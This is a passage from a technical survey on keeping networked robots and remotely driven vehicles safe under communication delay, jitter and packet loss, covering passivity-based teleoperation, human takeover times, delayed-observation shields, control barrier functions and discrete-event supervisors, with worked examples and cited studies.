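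A robot in danger can't wait 11 seconds to start its fallback, so the delay should apply only to the return to remote control. This still keeps the robot stable if both controllers are stable and each period under the fallback shrinks the error by more than the next period of remote control can enlarge it. It also stops a jammer from destabilising the robot by switching interference on and off, though the robot would then spend most of its time under the fallback controller.

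## Remote takeover by a human operator

In a takeover, a remote operator steers the robot continuously. Some operators watch video and use a joystick or a steering wheel. Others use *force-reflecting teleoperation*, in which a motorised handle pushes back with the forces the robot meets, so they can feel a part slot into place. Delay makes the operator's corrections late in both cases. With force feedback, it can also make the robot and the handle shake violently, even if the operator makes no mistake.

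### How delay creates energy

Suppose a robot arm grips a spring fixed to a wall. The operator moves a handle, the arm copies the movement, and the handle applies the spring's force to the operator's hand. Without delay, the handle feels like the spring, and releasing it returns all the energy the operator used to push it in.

With delay, the force at the handle corresponds to an earlier position of the arm. As the operator pushes in, the handle resists too weakly because the spring was less compressed at that earlier position. As the operator backs out, the handle pushes too hard because the spring was more compressed. The operator's hand therefore receives more energy than it put in, and the motors supply the difference.

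If the handle swings a distance *X* each way at an angular frequency *ω*, the spring has stiffness *K*, and the round trip takes *T*, the extra energy per cycle is

π*KX*² sin *ωT*.

With a spring stiffness of 1,000 N/m, swings of 1 cm, one cycle per second and a round-trip delay of 0.1 s, each cycle adds about 0.18 J, nearly four times the maximum energy stored in the spring. Friction and the operator's arm may absorb this energy. If they don't, the swings grow, and larger swings add more energy per cycle.

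*Passivity-based control for haptic teleoperation of a legged manipulator* (2021) describes this on a legged robot with an arm. The handle and the arm oscillated out of step, and the researchers froze the system as soon as the oscillations began to grow, to avoid damaging the hardware.

### Sending waves

A system is *passive* if it never gives out more energy than it has taken in. Springs, walls and tables are passive, and engineers usually assume that an operator's hand is too. Connecting passive parts produces a passive whole, so if the link were also passive, the system's oscillations couldn't keep growing.

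Anderson and Spong found a way to make a delayed link passive in 1989. Niemeyer and Slotine (1991), in *Stable adaptive teleoperation*, developed an equivalent method based on *wave variables*. Each end combines its velocity *v* and force *F* into two new quantities:

*u* = (*bv* + *F*)/√(2*b*) and *w* = (*bv* − *F*)/√(2*b*).

The constant *b*, which the designer chooses, is the wave impedance. The handle sends *u* to the robot, and the robot sends *w* back. Squaring and subtracting gives

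½(*u*² − *w*²) = *Fv*,

which is the mechanical power flowing from the handle towards the robot. Each wave therefore carries its own energy, ½*u*² or ½*w*² per second.

Let *h* mark the handle's end and *r* the robot's end, and suppose each wave takes a constant time *τ* to cross. The robot receives *u*ᵣ(*t*) = *u*ₕ(*t* − *τ*), and the handle receives *w*ₕ(*t*) = *w*ᵣ(*t* − *τ*). The energy that has entered the link at the handle, minus the energy that has left it at the robot, is

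*E*(*t*) = ½∫₀ᵗ (*u*ₕ² − *w*ₕ² − *u*ᵣ² + *w*ᵣ²) d*s*.

Every wave that has completed its crossing appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only the waves from the last *τ* seconds remain:

*E*(*t*) = ½∫ₜ₋τᵗ (*u*ₕ² + *w*ᵣ²) d*s* ≥ 0.

The link stores the energy of waves in transit and creates none for any constant delay, however long.

The operator feels extra drag as a result. Until the first wave returns, *w* is zero at the handle, so *F* = *bv* and the handle resists motion in proportion to its speed. With *b* at 20 N·s/m, moving it at 0.1 m/s takes 2 N even if the robot is touching nothing. Waves can also reflect back and forth between the two ends unless engineers match the controllers to *b*. *Passive Stability and Adaptive Control of Teleoperated System using Wave Variables* (2024) reports that even with matching, forces and velocities kept oscillating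 at longer delays, and adds predictors to counter this.

### Jitter and lost waves

The cancellation fails if the delay changes while waves are crossing. When the delay grows, the end of a signal takes longer to cross than its beginning, so the receiver plays it out more slowly. If the delay grows by 0.36 s every second, one second of signal lasts 1.56 s on arrival and delivers 56% more energy than the sender put in. A shrinking delay compresses the signal and removes energy.

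Lozano, Chopra and Spong, in *Passivation of Force Reflecting Bilateral Teleoperators with Time Varying Delay*, restore passivity by multiplying each arriving wave by a gain *f* that satisfies

*f*² ≤ 1 − d*τ*/d*t*.

In the example, the limit on *f* is 0.8, which cuts the wave's energy to 64% and exactly cancels the stretching. In a simulation by Lozano and colleagues with a steadily increasing delay, the robot's velocity grew without limit without the gain and stayed bounded with it. But to set the gain, engineers need to know how fast the delay can grow. Lozano and colleagues warn that a fixed gain chosen for the worst case is too conservative. It weakens every command, even when the network is working well.

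When a message goes missing, the receiver has to use another value in its place. Suppose the sender transmits wave values of 3, 1 and 1, and the network loses the last two. If each value *u* carries ½*u*² units of energy, the sender put in 5.5 units. A receiver that replaces the lost values with zero gives out 4.5 units, so the link has absorbed energy and remains passive. A receiver that repeats the 3 gives out 13.5 units, which is more than the sender put in, so the link is no longer passive.

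In *Stability and Transparency Analysis of a Bilateral Teleoperation*, Bakhshi, Talebi and colleagues (2017) use the same energy argument to prove stability over a link with losses, though they model the losses as a regular pattern. *Packet loss effects in passive telepresence systems* shows that holding the last received value can generate energy. Many controllers do this anyway because it gives smoother motion.

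In *Haptic Tele-Assembly over the Internet*, Hirche, Stanczyk and Buss sought both smooth motion and passivity. An operator in Munich screwed a bolt into a wall in Berlin over a link with a mean round trip of about 15 ms. In the recorded data, the link wasn't passive when the receiver simply held the last value, but it became passive once a filter removed rapid changes. Hirche and colleagues tuned the filter by trial and judgement, so the experiment supports using it on that link but doesn't prove that it works on others.

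Replacing lost waves with zeros has a drawback too, because the robot works out its position by adding up velocities, and a lost wave can leave it permanently out of line with the handle. Secchi, Stramigioli and Fantuzzi modify the robot's controller to remove this error. Sampling can also break passivity, even on a perfect network. *Discrete-time control of bilateral teleoperation systems* (2020) notes that an ordinary conversion from continuous to digital control does not preserve passivity, although engineers can choose one that does.

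### Damping only when the link owes energy

Wave variables change every signal, even when the link is working well. *Time-domain passivity control* instead tracks energy and intervenes only when the energy balance becomes negative. *Multi-DoF Time Domain Passivity Approach Based Drift Compensation for Telemanipulation* (Coelho, Ott and colleagues, 2019) describes the method.

Each message includes the total energy that has entered the link at the sender's end. The receiver subtracts the energy it has already given out and adds back what its damping has removed. Call the balance *W*. If *W* is positive, the receiver passes the velocity command on unchanged. If *W* is negative, it reduces the command by *βF*, where

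*β* = −*W*/(Δ*t*·*F*²)

and Δ*t* is the length of one control step. Suppose the robot is pressing with 10 N, the step is 1 ms, and the account is 0.002 J short. The controller takes 0.2 m/s off the command. Over that step, it removes 10 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.002 J, which is exactly the shortfall.

The method needs no model of the network and tolerates jitter and loss. Each message carries the total energy that has entered so far. This total only rises, so an old message can at worst lead the receiver to underestimate it and add more damping than necessary.

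The drawback is that the robot drifts from its commanded position, because it never makes the movement that the controller removed. Coelho and colleagues add the missing movement back whenever the energy account has a surplus. Their method avoids the force spikes that earlier versions of this correction caused. They tested it with round-trip delays of up to 700 ms.

### Collisions that passivity allows

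Passivity limits how much energy the robot can deliver to whatever it touches, but the operator can supply enough to hurt someone. Pushing the handle with 20 N through 10 cm puts in 2 J, enough to swing a 4 kg arm at 1 m/s. The arm can hit a person in the face at that speed without violating any passivity condition.

Passivity also does not make a command arrive sooner. If signals take 1.5 s to cross the network in each direction and the arm is moving at 0.2 m/s, the arm travels another 30 cm after the operator's hand stops.

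The proof also doesn't cover the operator's visual feedback. A person steering by delayed video can overcorrect and make the robot weave, like the automatic controller in the aisle whose gain was too high for its delay. When someone drives a car remotely with a wheel and a video screen, this visual loop is the main danger, and passivity barely applies.

### Move and wait

People cope with delayed visual feedback by making a small movement, stopping until they see its result, and then making the next one. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) found that most operators adopted this "move-and-wait" strategy without instruction. Because they waited after each movement, their errors couldn't build up unseen.

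Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested the strategy on a more capable arm at MIT. Running videotape between two recorders 26 inches apart delayed the picture by 3.5 s. Three people were able to stack blocks, move a peg between holes and fit a plate over a peg. The delay impaired the final precise positioning most. The time they took rose in proportion to the number of waits, so a task that takes 10 s without delay and needs eight 3.5 s waits would take about 38 s.

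The move-and-wait strategy also appears at much shorter delays. In *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays* (Pennington, 1983), four people guided a simulated probe into holes at delays of up to 2 s. They switched to move-and-wait at 0.25 s, the shortest delay tested. Task time rose linearly with delay, but alignment was as accurate at 2 s as with no delay.

These results depend on the scene staying still during each wait. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people doing a path-tracking task for remote surgery stayed accurate at delays above 1.5 s by moving and then pausing. When the researchers imposed a pace that prevented pausing, accuracy tended to get much worse above 1.5 s, and some people couldn't finish within the 90 s limit.

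A worker walking towards a robot limits how long the operator can take to respond, and so does moving traffic. A takeover that works well with a stationary crate can therefore fail in a busy aisle at the same delay.

### Predicting the picture and handing over the goal

Before the real picture arrives, a *predictive display* uses a model to show the operator where the robot should end up. The cue can be as simple as the arrow in Pennington's simulator, which appeared as soon as the computer received a command. Participants found the arrow most useful at the longer delays.

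Dinc, Heidersberger and colleagues (2026), in *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly*, describe a robot that scans its surroundings so that the operator can work without delay inside a virtual copy of the scene. They plan to draw the robot's confirmed, commanded and predicted positions separately, so that the operator doesn't mistake a predicted position for a confirmed one. The copy relies on a mostly static scene, so it can't account for a worker who walks into view after the last scan. The software that marks hazards also missed several rocks and craters in the test area.

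With *supervisory control*, the operator sets a goal and the robot carries it out using its own sensors. Communication delay affects how soon the robot receives a new goal, but not how quickly it corrects an error while pursuing one. McCandlish tested the idea at MIT in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1966), a year after Ferrell's paper.

The robot in the lunar system picks up an aluminium rail, carries it to a mock-up of a lander and presses it into two clips, after learning each skill from five demonstrations. Its first estimate of an object's position can be off by up to 1.6 cm, so it corrects itself near the target using its wrist camera. If an operator on Earth made these corrections instead, they would see the effect of each one about three seconds later.

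If a skill fails, the operator takes direct control over a link that uses time-domain passivity control. Dinc and colleagues found that the operator still had to move slowly to avoid damage, because the screen didn't show the arm's current position. They haven't yet measured operators' performance and workload in a trial.

### Steering a guidewire over a bad network

The clearest recent test of human operators under network faults is *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). Eight clinicians and eight engineering students steered a robot that pushes and turns a guidewire, a thin wire that doctors thread through blood vessels. Across 15 network settings, they made 480 attempts to reach one of two arteries in a transparent model of the vessels, with 150 s for each attempt.

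| Setting (one-way delay) | Successes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| 15 ms, almost no loss | 30 |
| 300 ms, almost no loss | 30 |
| 15 ms, 5% loss | 28 |
| 250 ms with jitter, 1% loss and limited bandwidth | 25 |

Delay alone made little difference. Attempts took an average of 9.5 s longer with a 300 ms delay than with a 15 ms delay, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and participants stayed confident. With only 32 attempts per setting, though, the study could have missed a moderate drop in the success rate.

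Jitter had at most a small effect. At a delay of 200 ms, failures rose from two to four as jitter increased from 20 to 80 ms, but chance could easily explain that difference. Completion times didn't change significantly. Even so, only two or three of the eight clinicians rated each of these settings acceptable.

Poor video did more harm. At 5% packet loss, all eight clinicians rated the connection unacceptable, although most attempts succeeded. In the combined setting, the video needed the link's entire capacity, so over 5% of video packets were lost even though the network was set to lose 1%. Errors rose from 0.56 to 1.91 per attempt. Participants' confidence was also more closely related to picture quality than to the delay they noticed.

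These results don't show that a remote operator can safely control every robot with a 300 ms delay. The model vessels didn't move, and the wire stayed put whenever the operator paused, so participants could slow down and look for longer. They were already concentrating on the task when each attempt began. Two of them also judged when the robot had responded by listening to its motors in the same room, a cue that a distant operator wouldn't have.

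Results from other medical studies are mixed. Chen and colleagues cite one in which adding up to a second of delay didn't significantly lengthen a coronary procedure, and another in which delayed or less frequent images were associated with dangerous uncontrolled movements in simulated brain procedures.

### The seconds before an operator can help

Driving gives the operator less freedom to pause. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* cites human studies in which longer delays worsened remote drivers' performance and their awareness of the scene. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports that the harm isn't proportional to the delay, but it focuses on an automated controller working from delayed video, so its thresholds may not apply to people.

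A remote takeover depends on the operator's skill as well as the network. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses remote driving on city streets in Las Vegas, with a safety driver able to intervene. Remote drivers braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience. An operator who takes over only a few times a month may never get that practice.

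These drivers were already in control, whereas an operator who receives an alert must first look at the screen, work out what is happening and decide what to do. Most evidence about this delay comes from people in partly automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) found average takeover times between 0.69 and 19.79 s across studies, with a mean of 2.72 s. The table adds half a second for the loop delay measured in a parked car over 5G, and uses the same robot and car as before.

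| Takeover time | Warehouse robot, total distance to stop | Car at 50 km/h, total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 s (fastest study) | 3.4 m | 33 m |
| 2.72 s (mean of studies) | 7.4 m | 61 m |
| 19.79 s (slowest study) | 42 m | 298 m |

Individual drivers vary even more. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 s when nothing was urgent, with a long tail of slow responses. It also cites research showing that a quick takeover isn't necessarily safe, because a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road.

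Remote operators will probably be slower than these drivers. A person in the car has felt it brake and turn, can look in any direction, and may have already noticed a nearby cyclist. A remote operator sees only what the cameras show and may have just been helping a different vehicle. An operator who watches one robot throughout could do better, but a company would then need about one operator per robot.

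### Taking over before or after the stop

In a takeover, reaction time includes both the loop delay and the time the operator needs to understand the scene and act. A safety claim must be based on the slow end of the distribution of operator times. For example, the two forklifts heading for the same junction at 2 m/s meet in ten seconds, which is ample time for an operator who takes 2.72 s, but an operator who takes 20 s will not have acted by then.

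Takeover can therefore work as a safety override when the operator is already watching and the danger develops slowly, as when a load comes loose over a minute. It can also work if the robot slows down when it sends a help request. At 0.4 m/s, the forklifts would take 50 s to reach the junction.

For faster hazards, the robot has to stop or start another fallback before the operator takes over. An operator who notices the danger should send a stop before trying to steer, because recognising it takes less time than working out how to drive around it. Once the robot is at rest in a safe place, the operator can recover it by making a move, waiting to see the result, and then making the next. On a link with a three-second delay, ten waits add half a minute, which is usually tolerable for moving a robot away from a fallen crate.

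If a car stops in a motorway lane and can't reach a safer place without help, the operator has to act under the same time pressure that makes takeover unreliable.

Recovery still needs protection on the robot, because the operator commands each movement from a delayed camera image. With a loop delay of half a second and a movement that lasts one second, a worker walking at 1.5 m/s can cover 2.25 m between the camera frame and the end of the movement. With a three-second delay, the worker can cover 6 m. The robot's own obstacle sensors should therefore be able to stop it throughout the takeover, whatever the operator commands.

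The form of the command also affects what the robot does when the link fails. If the operator ordered "forward at 0.2 m/s", the robot keeps going until a timer stops it. If the operator ordered "forward 10 cm", the robot finishes the movement and stops.

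## Safety checks that allow for out-of-date observations

A human operator steering by delayed video has to guess what has changed since the camera recorded it. An automatic check has the same problem, but it can account for every change that could have happened since. A shield, which replaces unsafe actions while the robot is running, can do this by treating safety as a game.

### Safety as a game

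The players are the robot and its environment, which includes everything the robot doesn't control. In each round, the environment moves first, for example when a worker takes a step or another car brakes, and the robot then picks an action. A model gives the next state. The robot loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state, such as a collision, and wins if it avoids unsafe states forever.

A computer solves the game by working backwards. It starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state from which the environment can force the robot into that set. It repeats this until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form a safe set like the one in Simplex, except that the robot may use any of its actions to stay inside, not only those of a fallback controller.

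In each state in the safe set, the robot has at least one action that keeps it in the set, whatever the environment does next. The shield permits all such actions and replaces any other, so it leaves the onboard policy as much freedom as the safety guarantee allows. With an up-to-date observation, the shield needs no memory, because the current state alone determines which actions are safe.

### One action for every possible state

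*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) extended the game to a shield whose latest observation is *δ* steps old. The shield has the state from *δ* steps ago and the robot's actions since then, but not the environment's moves. It works out every state the robot could be in now and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them.

Even if every possible state is safe on its own, there may be no single action that is safe in all of them. Suppose a robot is driving too fast to stop before a stack of pallets but can swerve around either side. A worker steps out from behind the stack, on the left or on the right. With a current observation, the robot swerves to the other side. With an observation that is one step old, the shield can't tell which side the worker chose, and each swerve hits the worker in one of the two cases. The delayed shield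 therefore has to slow the robot down before it gets that close to the stack.

Distance from danger is a poor guide to how much delay a robot can tolerate. Cano Córdoba (2025) proves in the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* that for any delay there are games in which the robot can no longer guarantee avoiding a collision, even though it is still arbitrarily many steps away from one. But if the environment never has a choice, the shield can calculate the current state exactly from an old observation, so the robot can safely pass one step from danger under any delay. A warehouse comes close to that case if all the other machines follow a fixed timetable and no people enter.

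The list of past actions makes the game larger. With three possible actions and a delay of three steps, each observed state has 27 possible lists. Because a state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one, Cano Córdoba and colleagues save work by solving the game for a delay of one step, discarding the lost states, and then moving on to two steps.

### Shielded cars in a simulator

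The 2023 experiments used CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario, two cars approached an intersection without traffic lights, and the shield had to prevent a collision whatever the other car did. The game recorded each car's distance from the intersection in steps of 2 m and its speed in steps of 1 m/s, which gives about 1.15 million combinations. Every 0.5 s, each car could accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at the same rate or coast.

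The team made CARLA's standard driving program more reckless, but the shielded car still had no collisions in any of the scenarios they tested. With longer delays, the shield braked earlier. It also switched on and off more often, because it guarded against the other car's worst possible behavior, which seldom occurred.

In a second scenario, pedestrians near a crosswalk could move 1 m in any direction at each step. The shield had to keep the car from exceeding 2 m/s within 5 m of a pedestrian ahead of it. The car never broke this rule, but it occasionally entered a state for which the shield had no safe action, because the game rounds positions and speeds. The proof covers only the game, so the team overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power in the game to narrow the gap with the simulator.

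The table adds results from a simpler test, in which a robot on a grid collects treasures while a child chases it.

| Delay in steps | Treasures in 2,000 moves (grid) | Shield interventions (grid) | Time to compute the shield (car scenario) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 | 1.5 s |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 | 13 s |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 | 48 s |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 | 167 s |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected over a third fewer treasures than with no delay. At every delay, it did somewhat better when the shield gave it a list of permitted actions to choose from than when the shield replaced its choice afterwards.

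The computation runs before the car drives, so 167 s is no obstacle, but the bigger concern is how quickly the time grows with each added step of delay. The first step multiplied it by almost nine, the second by about 3.7 and the third by about 3.5. These three steps of 0.5 s cover a delay of 1.5 s. Covering the same delay in steps of 50 ms would take 30 steps, and even if each further step multiplied the time by only 3.5, the computation would last billions of years. Designers who want to allow for long delays therefore have to accept coarse time steps.

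According to Cano Córdoba's thesis, the method isn't ready for use in today's technology. The thesis points out that the shield's behaviour is undefined whenever something happens that the model excludes, and that preparing for the worst case can make a car so cautious that people stop trusting it.

### When the delay varies

A shield built for a fixed delay treats every observation as if it had the maximum possible delay. The method in *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification* (Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali, 2023) uses fresher observations when they arrive. The robot sends its observations to a cloud controller, which sends back actions, and a shield on the robot filters those actions.

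They model this as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. The state of their delayed version has three parts:

(latest observed state, actions taken since then, current delay).

If no action arrives during a step, the delay grows by one and the robot's latest action joins the list. If an action based on the current state arrives, the delay drops to zero and the list empties. If an action based on an older state arrives, the list keeps only what the robot has done since that state. The designers use recorded network delays to estimate how likely each case is.

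The shield scores each action by the probability of staying safe after it if every later choice is the safest available. It permits any action whose score is at least a threshold *q*. If no action reaches the threshold, it permits only the one with the highest score.

The robot's overall probability of staying safe can fall below the threshold *q*, because a controller can keep choosing actions that only just pass. Suppose an action causes a collision 5% of the time and otherwise returns the robot to where it was, while standing still is perfectly safe. With *q* at 0.95, the shield permits the risky action every time. After 14 such choices, the robot is more likely than not to have collided.

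Narasimhan and colleagues therefore raise *q* in small steps. At each step, they calculate the overall probability of safety with the shield applied to the actual controller, and they stop when that probability reaches the level the designer asked for. Nobody can predict exactly what a human operator will do, so if an operator chooses the actions, the calculation assumes the worst sequence the shield permits. No threshold can make the system safer than the best possible controller would.

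They give the size of the delayed model as

|*S*| · (|*Act*| + 1)^*τ* · (*τ* + 1),

where |*S*| is the number of basic states, |*Act*| the number of actions and *τ* the maximum delay in steps. For 100 states, three actions and a maximum delay of three steps, this gives 100 × 4³ × 4 = 25,600.

The formula gives an upper limit, since it counts impossible combinations such as three stored actions with a delay of zero. Only 100 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27) = 4,000 combinations can occur, and the state counts reported for the simulations match this smaller calculation. The number still grows exponentially with the maximum delay, so a maximum of ten steps would turn the 100 states into nearly nine million. The largest model had about 1.28 million states, and computing its safety probabilities took a little over an hour.

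The hardware test used two cars at one-tenth scale. The second car followed the first and sent laser scans over congested Wi-Fi to a server, which replied with speed commands. It had to follow as quickly as possible without coming closer than 0.2 m, and it broke that limit without the shield. With the shield, the average gap was under 1.25 m while delays were below 100 ms, and about 1.5 m once they rose to around 200 ms. A shield that used the recorded pattern of delays let the car follow more closely than one that always assumed the maximum delay, and both kept the car at least 0.2 m away.

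The test shows that the method works on a real wireless link. Confirming a particular probability of safety would take far more driving. The test's threshold of 0.95 applied to each action rather than to a whole drive.

The design depends on the shield running on the robot, where it can read the time stamp on each command, has a record of every action the robot has taken, and can reach the motors without a network. The design also needs a maximum delay, because the model has no states for longer delays. A watchdog timer can enforce that maximum, but the designers must then model the switch to the fallback controller, so that the fallback starts only from states it can handle.

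### Moving the check off the robot

A remote monitor that supervises an onboard policy has no record of what the policy has done since the robot sent its latest observation. By the time that observation arrives, the robot may be doing something else.

The CARLA game shows how much this adds. A car that can speed up or slow down by 2 m/s² can change its speed by up to 1 m/s in half a second. Its position can then differ by up to

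½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 m

in either direction from where it would be at constant speed. The shield in CARLA had this uncertainty about the other car only. A remote monitor with half a second of delay would have it about both cars.

For a robot in an aisle, the uncertainty in speed matters more, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Suppose the warehouse robot last reported a speed of 1 m/s, can reach 2 m/s, and starts braking as soon as the round trip ends. The table shows how much clear floor the monitor must require. The middle column assumes the monitor can rely on the robot to hold its speed.

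| Round trip | Clear floor, actions known | Clear floor, actions unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.35 m | 0.47 m |
| 0.25 s | 0.50 m | 0.88 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 1.75 m |
| 1 s | 1.25 m | 2.75 m |

At half a second, the missing record costs a metre of floor, which is more than the delay itself costs.

Cano Córdoba's thesis has a theorem that fits this case, though its subject is a shield with limited memory. If the shield has only the last *μ* of the *δ* actions, every state it can treat as safe must be at least

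*δ* − *μ* + 1

steps from leaving the safe set. With the full list, one step is enough to meet this condition. A monitor with no record of the policy's actions has *μ* = 0, so with a delay of three steps it needs at least four. It has to allow for any action at all by the onboard policy, as the SOTER switching rule does.

The robot can remove this uncertainty by sending, with each observation, the actions it will take during the coming round trip, and then carrying them out unchanged. The monitor can calculate where the robot will be when the reply arrives, and it approves or replaces the action that comes next. This turns the remote check into the delayed game, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe as deciding each action *δ* steps in advance. In the half-second example, the robot again needs 0.75 m of clear floor.

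A learned policy may output something different a moment after sending its plan, so a small program beside the motors has to store the plan and carry it out. The commitment covers only the robot's motion, so the monitor still has to allow for a worker walking at 1.5 m/s, who can cover 0.75 m in half a second.

The main drawback is that the robot stops reacting to its own cameras for half a second at a time. If a worker steps out at close range, that is worse than having no remote monitor. The robot should therefore be able to brake at any moment, which adds only a few cases for the monitor to check. With three actions per step and five steps per round trip, a robot that reports nothing could have followed any of 243 sequences, whereas one that follows its reported plan or brakes from some point onwards has only six. In most of these, the robot stops partway along a path that the monitor has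 already checked, but the monitor must still make sure that it wouldn't stop somewhere dangerous, such as in the middle of a junction.

A looser commitment can be nearly as good. If an onboard limiter holds the robot to 1 m/s, the worst case in a straight aisle is that it keeps driving at that speed, so 0.75 m is enough and the policy can still slow down. Limiting acceleration also helps. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) extends shields to rules about how fast quantities change. It lists delayed-observation shields among its closest predecessors because both add a finite memory to the game. If such a shield on the robot halved the permitted acceleration, it would halve the monitor's uncertainty about both position and speed.

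### Barrier functions and late commands

Shields need a finite list of states, and a robot arm with seven joints has far too many. A *control barrier function* avoids the list by using a formula to give each state a number *h*, which is negative when the state is unsafe and grows with the margin of safety. A filter permits an action only if

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − *γ*) · *h*(current state),

where *γ* is greater than 0 and at most 1. With *γ* at 0.2, the robot may use up at most a fifth of its remaining margin in each step, so it approaches the limit ever more slowly and never crosses it. If the proposed action fails the test, the filter substitutes the nearest one that passes.

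When commands take effect late, this test checks the wrong state, because the robot will carry out the commands already on their way whatever the filter does now. In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) instead test the state in which the new command will take effect. They predict that state by running a model forward from the current state through the pending commands. For example, if a robot is 3 m from a wall and driving toward it at 2 m/s, and the pending commands will hold that speed for another half second, the test treats the robot as 2 m from the wall.

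This requires an accurate value for the delay. If the delay is really 0.7 s, the robot will be 0.4 m closer to the wall than the filter calculated. Kiss and colleagues add a margin for such errors. The margin is large near the edge of the safe set and small well inside it, so the filter doesn't hold the robot back in open space. The guarantee holds only while the effect of the errors stays within an assumed bound.

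Motor limits cause another problem, because a late correction usually has to be larger and the brakes may not be strong enough to deliver it. Kiss and colleagues give a condition for when one command can satisfy both the safety test and the motor limits.

The position of the filter matters even when the remote side has a full record of the commands. Beger, Chen and Hirche (2026), in *Where to Put Safety?*, compare a filter on the robot, which has fresh measurements, with the same test inside a remote controller that plans ahead from a predicted state. Suppose both pass the test with the same margin *Δ* to spare. The local filter remains safe against random knocks of up to *Δ* per step. The remote controller tolerates knocks of only

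*Δ*/*G* − *d*,

where *G* reflects the errors that build up during the expected delay, and *d* the effect of any further delay that the controller didn't expect.

If errors neither grow nor shrink by themselves, and the expected delay is *n* steps, then for the first step of the plan

*G* = (*n* + 1) + (1 − *γ*) · *n*.

When *γ* is 0.2 and the delay is five steps, *G* is 10. A test that tolerates knocks of 5 cm when it runs on the robot then tolerates knocks of at most 5 mm when it runs at the far end of the network. The tolerance shrinks even more for a machine whose errors grow, such as a balancing robot.

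The local filter looks only one step ahead, so it may swerve late or leave the robot stuck in front of an obstacle. Beger and colleagues combine it with the remote controller, which plans a route around obstacles while the filter corrects each command with fresh measurements. Safety then depends on the local filter, and the remote controller may relax its own safety test when it can't find a plan that passes.

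In this design, the remote controller chooses every command. An onboard policy that chose its own actions without reporting them would add to the prediction error, so a remote monitor would tolerate even less than the formula suggests.

### A probability of safety over a lossy link

A *barrier certificate* can account for messages that the network loses at random. It is a function *B* of the state of the robot and its controller that meets three conditions. It is at most *η* wherever the robot may start and at least *β* wherever the robot is unsafe. Averaged over noise and lost messages, it rises by at most *c* per step. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within *N* steps is then at most

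(*η* + *cN*)/*β*.

After *N* steps, the average of *B* is at most *η* + *cN*, so only a limited fraction of runs can have reached the unsafe region, where *B* is high.

In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Control Systems with Wireless Communication Networks*, Akbarzadeh, Soudjani and Lavaei (2023) applied this to a simulated electric motor with a remote controller. Each link delivered 90% of its messages. They proved that the motor's current would stay within its limits for 100 steps with at least 97.68% probability.

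*Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (Akbarzadeh, Mamduhi and Lavaei, 2025) extends the earlier work to delayed measurements. It tests a controller on a simulated electrical circuit, using measurements that are three steps old and links that deliver 93% of measurements and 90% of commands. The safety certificate guarantees that the circuit stays safe for 100 steps with a probability of at least 90%. The controller gets no confirmation of which commands arrived and treats them all as delivered, while the circuit repeats the last command whenever one is missing. The circuit stayed safe in 20 simulated runs with a three-step delay, but became unsafe under the same controller when the delay was four steps.

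These guarantees are too weak for a robot near people. At 20 steps a second, a 97.68% chance of safety over 100 steps allows a failure every few minutes. The bound on the chance of failure also rises with time because of the term *cN*. With the values for the circuit, it reaches 100% after about 3,800 steps, or just over three minutes at the same rate. The true risk may be far lower, but the certificate doesn't prove that.

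Both proofs also assume that the network loses each message independently, so they don't cover a 300 ms gap in which every message fails. They apply to a remote controller that issues all the commands, rather than a monitor that supervises an onboard policy.

### Delay counted in events

Some safety rules concern the order of events more than positions and speeds. For example, a robot must not enter a junction while a worker is inside, however fast either is moving. Engineers can describe such a workplace as a *discrete-event system*, which changes only when an event occurs, such as "worker enters" or "robot leaves". Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of supervision for these systems in the 1980s. A supervisor watches the events and can forbid some, such as the robot entering the junction, but not others, such as the worker entering. It can enforce a rule only if the events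 it can't forbid never break the rule by themselves.

With no delay, the junction rule is easy to enforce. When the worker enters, the supervisor forbids the robot to enter. But if one more event can happen before that order reaches the robot, the robot can follow the worker into the junction before the order arrives.

An earlier warning solves this. If a sensor reports "worker approaching" before the worker can enter, the supervisor can forbid the robot from entering. Even if the worker enters while the order is on its way, the order reaches the robot before it can follow. If two events can occur before the order arrives, this warning also comes too late. The supervisor then has to forbid the robot from entering at all times, unless it can also lock the worker's gate. Whether a slow network is good enough depends on how many events can occur during the delay, so it may be adequate at a quiet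 junction but useless at a busy one.

The supervisor also has to keep track of the messages still in transit. With four kinds of event and three messages in transit, there are 64 possible sequences, and the number grows exponentially with each added message. Cano Córdoba and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Stavros Tripakis on discrete-event systems for this kind of growth, which also slows down their shields.

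Lost messages are harder to handle than delayed ones. If the network can lose the report "worker approaching", the supervisor can't infer from silence that the aisle is empty, so it has to keep the robot out all the time.

Engineers can detect lost reports with a heartbeat. They add a clock tick to the list of events, and the sensor reports "nobody near" at every tick while the area is clear, so a missing report counts as a warning. The robot's permission to enter should also expire after a set number of ticks, because the network can lose the order that withdraws it.

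## Keeping safe fallbacks available while a slow remote monitor decides

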